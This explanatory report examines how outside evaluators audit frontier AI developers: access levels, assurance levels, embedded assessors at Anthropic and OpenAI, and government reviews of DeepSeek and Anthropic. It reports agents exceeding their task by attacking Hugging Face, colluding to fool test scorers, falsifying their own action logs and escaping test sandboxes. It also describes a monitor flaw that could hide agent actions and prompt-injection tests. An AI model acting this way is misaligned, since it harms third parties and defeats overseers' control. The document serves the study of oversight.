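Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, and Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, consider the security risks of granting it:

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What the evaluator can conclude | Main security risks |
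|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers and basic documents, sometimes with the written reasoning or a version that does not refuse | Whether known methods reveal dangerous abilities or easy ways around the safeguards | Someone learns to defeat the safeguards, or trains a copycat model on the answers |
| Partial internal access | The probability the model gives each token, some activations, and the ability to train the model further on chosen examples | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and of weaknesses that queries miss | Someone works out design secrets or removes safeguards |
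| Full internal access | Weights, all activations and detailed development records | The most accurate estimate of risk, including some hidden abilities, but no proof that none remain | Someone steals the model or secretly alters it |

Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or investigate a strange result, so full access to the weights might be of little use to them. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much before release that the evaluators describe a version nobody uses.

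Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the risks of different forms of access to an AI model. They rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous, because a change could affect every later user. An evaluator who can read the weights can steal the model, but can't sabotage it with that access alone. For query access, they rate the danger of someone learning to bypass safeguards as high and the danger of model theft as medium. The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

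In at least one serious leak, the full weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. This is a good reason not to send evaluators a copy, but it is not a reason to stop them from examining the weights on the developer's own computers. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure environments from which nobody can export files, along with logged sessions, vetted staff and accounts that expire automatically. A careful operator applies much the same controls to a supplier's engineers, but here the developer, as the supplier, applies them to its examiners and could also use security as an excuse to withhold evidence.

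### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors may both report that they found no serious problem when one had three weeks with an API and the other had two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. Unlike Common Criteria's similar-sounding levels, the AALs mainly measure how little the auditors had to take on trust:

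| Level | Typical length | What the auditors still assume | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them is true | Achievable already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | The areas they sample are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
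| AAL-3 | Several years | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors use an API and a limited set of company documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but they would probably miss a gap between the documents and what employees do. At AAL-2, they get partial access to the model's internals, interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This should catch sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a secret training run.

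AAL-2 may be adequate for a supplier whose only fault is poor engineering, but only the top two levels are designed to deal with malice. At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything in the company and watch its training and releases as they happen. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections, several independent teams, and tests that destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4 to be strong enough for a treaty between the United States and China. Even at that level, auditors could not predict whether a government would give the company an order next year, although continuous monitoring might detect the result quickly.

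The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not feasible in January 2026, for both technical and organisational reasons. Auditors could not reliably account for all of a company's computing, or prove which data and calculations had produced a model. Secure environments for joint testing by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had worked only on small systems outside normal use. AAL-3 would also need someone other than the developer to pay the auditors, and an oversight body to inspect their audits. AAL-4 would need logs across the company's computers that nobody could secretly alter, and probably a government with the authority to enforce inspections. The readiness dates are best treated as hopes, because they assumed large investments beginning soon.

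Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that conduct or promote such assessments, and would benefit from more demand for them. But they are frank about how little the audits at the bottom of their scale establish.

### Findings that expire when their assumptions fail

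A developer can change a model's system prompt for every customer in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit finding list its validity conditions, the facts that must remain true for the finding to count. If one stops being true, the finding would be automatically suspended or downgraded until the auditors have reviewed it. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, the maker does the first analysis of an update.

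Auditors might review the developer's management once or twice a year and examine new models at release. Software would continuously monitor the filters and the API's behaviour for changes.

Deciding which changes to an AI system should cancel an audit finding is difficult. If correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt is enough, findings will be cancelled so often that customers will learn to ignore the warnings. But a developer could remove every filter and keep the finding if only a new model counts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold for AI. An auditor can at least set the conditions before the developer makes a change, when neither side knows whom they will favour.

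### One finding, three conditions and three events

Suppose Northline uses an AI assistant from an invented company, Calder, to summarise fault reports. Customers write some of these reports, so an attacker could hide instructions to the assistant in one. The auditors try 3,000 reports with hidden instructions, and version 3.1 of the assistant obeys none of them. They publish a finding that it resists such attacks, on three conditions:

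1. The weights, system prompt and filters are the ones they tested.
2. The assistant can read reports and write summaries, and has no other tools.
3. No credible report shows the assistant obeying hidden instructions in real use.

In March, Calder releases version 3.2, which writes better summaries. The hash of the weights changes, so the first condition fails and the finding no longer covers the assistant Calder is offering, even though nobody has shown that version 3.2 is worse. Northline's contract lets it keep version 3.1 for 30 days, and in that time the auditors repeat their 3,000 tests on the new version. It passes, and they reissue the finding for version 3.2.

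In June, Calder adds a tool that lets the assistant restart base stations. The weights have the same hash as before, so the model would still pass an identity check, but the second condition fails. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction could now cut off a district, whereas before it could only write a bad summary, which an engineer might notice. The auditors test the assistant with the tool, and it obeys the hidden instruction in six of 3,000 reports, or 0.2%. If attackers sent Northline 20 such reports a day, they would succeed on average about once every 25 days. The auditors refuse to extend the finding, and Northline switches the tool off. Since this restores the configuration the auditors approved in March, the earlier finding applies again without further tests.

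In September, another of Calder's customers reports that the assistant obeyed a hidden instruction of a type the auditors had not tried. Calder has changed nothing, and the first two conditions still hold, but the third fails because the incident shows that the tests were too narrow. Northline has its engineers read the fault reports themselves while the auditors reproduce the attack. Calder then adds a filter to block the attack. Because the filter changes the tested system, the auditors have to repeat the old tests as well as the new one, in case the filter has introduced another weakness, as Huawei's patch for its fixed access equipment did.

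Northline could have detected the new weights through hardware attestation and the new tool through its own records of what the assistant did. It learned of the attack only because another customer spoke up. Calder may have known about the attack for weeks, and an evaluator working inside Calder would have had a better chance of hearing about it in time.

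## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders mostly examined a model through an API for a short time before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading frontier AI developers, then agreed to let evaluators stay longer and see more. In the summer of 2026, both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

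### Testing a model just before release

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, did much of the earlier work. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the company supplied the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic had a similar chance to edit the summary of METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. That summary covered whether the model could speed up AI research, but not whether it behaved as its developers intended.

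Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how a lack of time also kept the UK's AI Security Institute from properly testing the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said that it had fixed a known weakness and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not check this, so the public had only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

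A bigger limitation is that employees may use a model long before its release, and some models never reach the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. An evaluator who gets a model and a list of claims may never learn about other experiments inside the company.

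### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

By then METR had started to examine more than finished models. Anthropic writes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of serious harm, and it asked METR to review them. For the first review, METR (2025) received internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by corrupting research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. According to METR (2026), Anthropic argued in part that models trained under its current practices were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals of their own. METR reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February and another version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) promised a further update if the public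 text differed in any way that affected its opinion.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used similar evidence to assess a February 2026 report, this time on the danger of AI systems doing AI research. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on nonpublic evidence. In October and November, METR published reviews of the sections of Anthropic's August report on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and automated research.

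In these reviews, METR examines an argument Anthropic wrote, and most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic. A good reviewer can find weak reasoning this way, and interviews may expose a gap between the documents and what people do. But a company that wanted to hide something could leave it out of the report, much as a router maker can leave its riskiest feature outside a Common Criteria evaluation.

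METR had also tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. Four months later, OpenAI's agents acted against the company's wishes on a large scale.

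### The July incidents

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one particular flaw, and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible as set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces what the agents did next.

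OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Much of the traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the tests. From 11 July, about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that this was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to get the answers. The agents were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

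About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. Pre-release tests, however good, would therefore probably not have covered that model.

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments, then got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR began investigating those incidents too. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that ordinary users are much less exposed. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower in the normal ChatGPT setup, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday use. These are the companies' own findings, and they cover the risk to customers, not to third parties like Hugging Face.

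### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their 29 July agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, which was whether the tests themselves contributed to the misbehaviour.

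Under the agreement, the investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

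The investigators originally had two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and its reasoning), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators used their draft reports to point out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They already had some of these, and the new ones brought the total to about 1,300.

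To check whether they now had nearly all the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript where each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but because sections of some transcripts were missing, they could see only a little over 90% of it. This is an excellent way to test a supplier's evidence, because the board was a separate record they could compare with the transcripts. OpenAI also expanded the data it provided in less than three weeks, whereas Huawei took years to hand over its full source code.

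The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to finish them. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. These assistants produced over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no case of deliberate deception by their assistants, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

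The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since in at least 7% of them an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. METR argued in October that AI companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

The investigators could not run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

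OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the engagement. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether important information was missing, and they wrote that none was, except where noted.

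METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their account is still strong evidence of what the agents did, since it includes many findings that were unwelcome to OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of why the model behaved this way, and no evidence of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

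### Attacking the monitoring systems

From 21 July to 11 August, while that investigation was going on, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood worked at OpenAI, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. They could study the system's code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had escorts on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

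The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators have not verified those patches, and someone needs to, as with Huawei's patches.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic that spring and also found several vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two people produced useful results in three weeks, so this form of verification looks cheap. It works well because the evaluators have a definite target and can demonstrate success, but a short visit could not show that a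 company has no serious problems anywhere.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. He pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on 12 September to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment.

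The negotiations were difficult. Companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The worry about leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

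Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

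METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Suppose METR finds that a safety test failed, and Anthropic removes a paragraph about it, saying the paragraph describes the model's architecture. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic removed evidence about a safety test and that METR considers the removal unjustified.

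Excluding architecture could still become a problem. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. How much this matters will depend on how broadly Anthropic defines architecture when METR asks for information Anthropic would rather not share.

Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the evaluators will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. His firm's business may incline him to favour more auditing, but the experience at OpenAI supports his argument. HCSEC, with about 40 staff, faced the same problem.

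Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but a bank does not choose its regulator, and examiners have legal powers if the bank refuses to cooperate. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else.

### SecureBio and Accenture

METR has the widest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the narrowest level investigate a specific question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR has employee-like access and much the same publication rights as evaluators at the middle level.

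SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is at the narrowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Some caution is reasonable, since careless publication about biological weapons could be dangerous. But all evaluators at this level need permission to publish, whatever the subject, and a company may be slowest to approve unfavourable findings.

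Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work of testing models, trying to break them and checking that they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay for this work directly. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Even if Faculty's engineers are honest, Accenture has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. Huawei's funding of HCSEC raised a similar concern, though HCSEC had no separate business that depended on Huawei's sales.

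### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a company's staff, so those staff need to know what they may say. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and says the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had posted publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks.

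Balesni and Korbak said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. The three also published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, calling on the company to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety.

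OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to give more detail about individual employees, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

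Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the Wall Street Journal's report did not link the dismissals to that work. Press reports did not identify the information or the group that received it, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a real rule while trying to tell an evaluator something they thought important.

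Whoever was right, employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator, and who don't know exactly what those colleagues did, will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said that, depending on the assessment, assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models.

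Apollo's terms are the clearest. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
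- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under another rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a training run rewarded models for hiding their mistakes, Apollo could check the training records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it works less well for problems that nobody wrote down, which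 are often the ones evaluators most need employees to tell them about.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. METR can set its own priorities within the run, and will examine saved versions of the model, training records and reports from the monitoring system. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though other runs may differ from it. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

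Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended, and suggest what the tests are missing. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, and will help OpenAI watch training runs and correct problems. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI is an odd choice of assessor.

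### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Altman had promised employee-level access, and these agreements provide less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information from it for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an assessor's team. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is hardly neutral, but these criticisms are based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves.

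OpenAI partly conceded the point in a footnote, which says that METR's work will be "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz calls the four organisations credible and welcomes OpenAI's decision to bring them in, but agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the earlier and stronger pledge.

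OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with longer embedded work to follow. It says some investigations need sustained work on site, while others can rely on released models or public documents. That is true, and it may well be wise to try narrow projects first, but neither point explains why OpenAI should choose which employees Apollo meets. For now the pledge is unmet, and four months with staff selected by the supplier would give assurance closer to AAL-2 than to the deeper AAL-3.

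### What evaluators want in their agreements

In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's role at Anthropic fails this test. The rule would exclude many large consulting firms, which sell services to AI companies or resell their products, and leave most of the work to a few small nonprofits.

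Those nonprofits need funding. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse payment from the companies. Smaller groups may not be able to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Donors can also lose interest or have their own views about AI. A fee that every developer pays into a common fund would avoid some of these difficulties, as long as the developers did not control who received the money.

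On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would matter most at OpenAI after the dismissals. They would help less if the company still chose the interviewees, since a manager could leave out colleagues who have doubts. Timely publication matters because a finding about a model may be of little use once the developer has replaced that model.

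METR also wants evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones. This standard is more useful than "deep access" because anyone can compare the evaluator's access with the employee's.

METR wants investigations of incidents to go further than its agreement with OpenAI allowed. Under a July proposal described by The Decoder, investigators would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a shorter one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the shorter kind, and someone still needs to do a full one.

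### How the arrangements compare with HCSEC

HCSEC worked under government supervision, while the AI evaluators so far depend on the companies' agreement.

| | HCSEC | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Huawei | Independent nonprofit | Separate organisations |
| Funding | Huawei, except for the yearly audit | METR's own funds | METR takes no payment, by its own policy |
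| Choice of tests | The centre, operators and the NCSC, with the NCSC's approval | METR, within its access | Agreed with OpenAI; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Access | Code and equipment that Huawei delivered | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Differs by assessor; OpenAI approves or selects much of it |
| Publication | Yearly public report until 2021; detailed results only for the parties concerned | No prior approval; METR may dispute redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, with redactions and a rule on employees' statements |
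| Power to stop a release | None; operators decided | None announced | None announced |
| Audit of independence | Yearly, by an accountancy firm | None announced | None announced |

METR's position at Anthropic is better than HCSEC's in some respects. Anthropic does not set METR's pay, and METR can complain publicly in its own name. METR also works directly in Anthropic's systems, so it does not have to wait for deliveries as HCSEC did.

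HCSEC was in a stronger position than METR is if the supplier stopped cooperating, because Huawei risked losing its British sales. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could protest, but its agreement doesn't let it stop Anthropic from selling the next version of Claude. The risk of losing access could make METR reluctant to use its freedom to publish, and Wijk and colleagues have described feeling a milder form of this pressure at OpenAI.

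An audit could help show whether such pressure has any effect. The first audit of HCSEC, for example, exposed Huawei's control over the examiners' bonuses. At an AI company, an auditor could record how often evaluators asked for data and how long they waited, list the interviews the company refused, and compare drafts of the evaluators' reports with the published versions. The auditor would have to come from outside METR and Anthropic, because both have reasons to say the arrangement is working well.

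## How governments assess AI suppliers

A government can be an AI company's customer, regulator or technical evaluator. As a customer, it decides whether officials and soldiers may use the company's models. As a regulator, it sets rules for developers whether or not it buys from them, and as an evaluator, it tests their models. Different offices of one government can treat the same company differently. On 25 September 2026, an American appeals court let the Defense Department keep treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and four days later President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

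### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

Several governments restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, soon after its R1 model became popular in January 2025. Australia banned its products from government devices that February. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, where the state could demand it, so officials didn't need to test the model to justify a ban. They made a single judgment about the supplier, much as Australia had done with Huawei.

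But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, and a customer who runs them on its own computers need not send anything to China. The remaining worry is how the model behaves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of this in September 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests.

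In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents running on leading American models. In another test, which used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These large gaps are good evidence of weak safeguards but not of a back door, which CAISI would have struggled to find anyway.

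The Commerce Department also promotes American technology, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. Readers therefore have some reason to ask whether CAISI chose comparisons that favoured American models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests on them.

DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the day before CAISI published its evaluation. But customers who had downloaded R1-0528 could keep using it, and DeepSeek could not alter their copies. A finding about downloaded weights can therefore stay valid longer than one about a model behind an API, although attackers may still discover new methods.

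Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a commentary on another powerful Chinese model, reported that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. It objected that such bans restrict who may supply AI without limiting what it may do. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were American and ran on American chips. This is a good argument against judging safety by nationality. Running downloaded weights on one's own computers also removes much of the danger from China's ability to give the developer orders.

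### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had examined Anthropic quite thoroughly before it turned against the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. After 18 months of vetting, the department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. In June 2025, Anthropic's model Claude received the highest level of government approval for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The next month, the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

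That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The department formally designated it in early March, under two laws.

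The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior official. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain back doors. But Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it or see what the department asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

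Judge Rita Lin noted that the government's records contained no discussion of this testing and no explanation of why it would miss hidden biases. The government could have pointed out that no test can rule out a secret trigger, but it conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the designation did not meet the requirements of the first law. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Other agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

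A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

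The appeals court's reading covers a supplier that is honest and competent but openly limits what its product may do. Testing can show whether a particular version refuses a particular task, but it cannot make Anthropic supply a version without the limits. A customer that can't accept those limits may sensibly buy elsewhere, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could have simply stopped buying, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer said the department had needed to act quickly.

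Stopping purchases would have ended the department's own use of Claude, but not use by contractors working on defence systems, so the department had some reason to want a wider restriction. But the appeals court's reading may reach much further. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off customers who don't pay.

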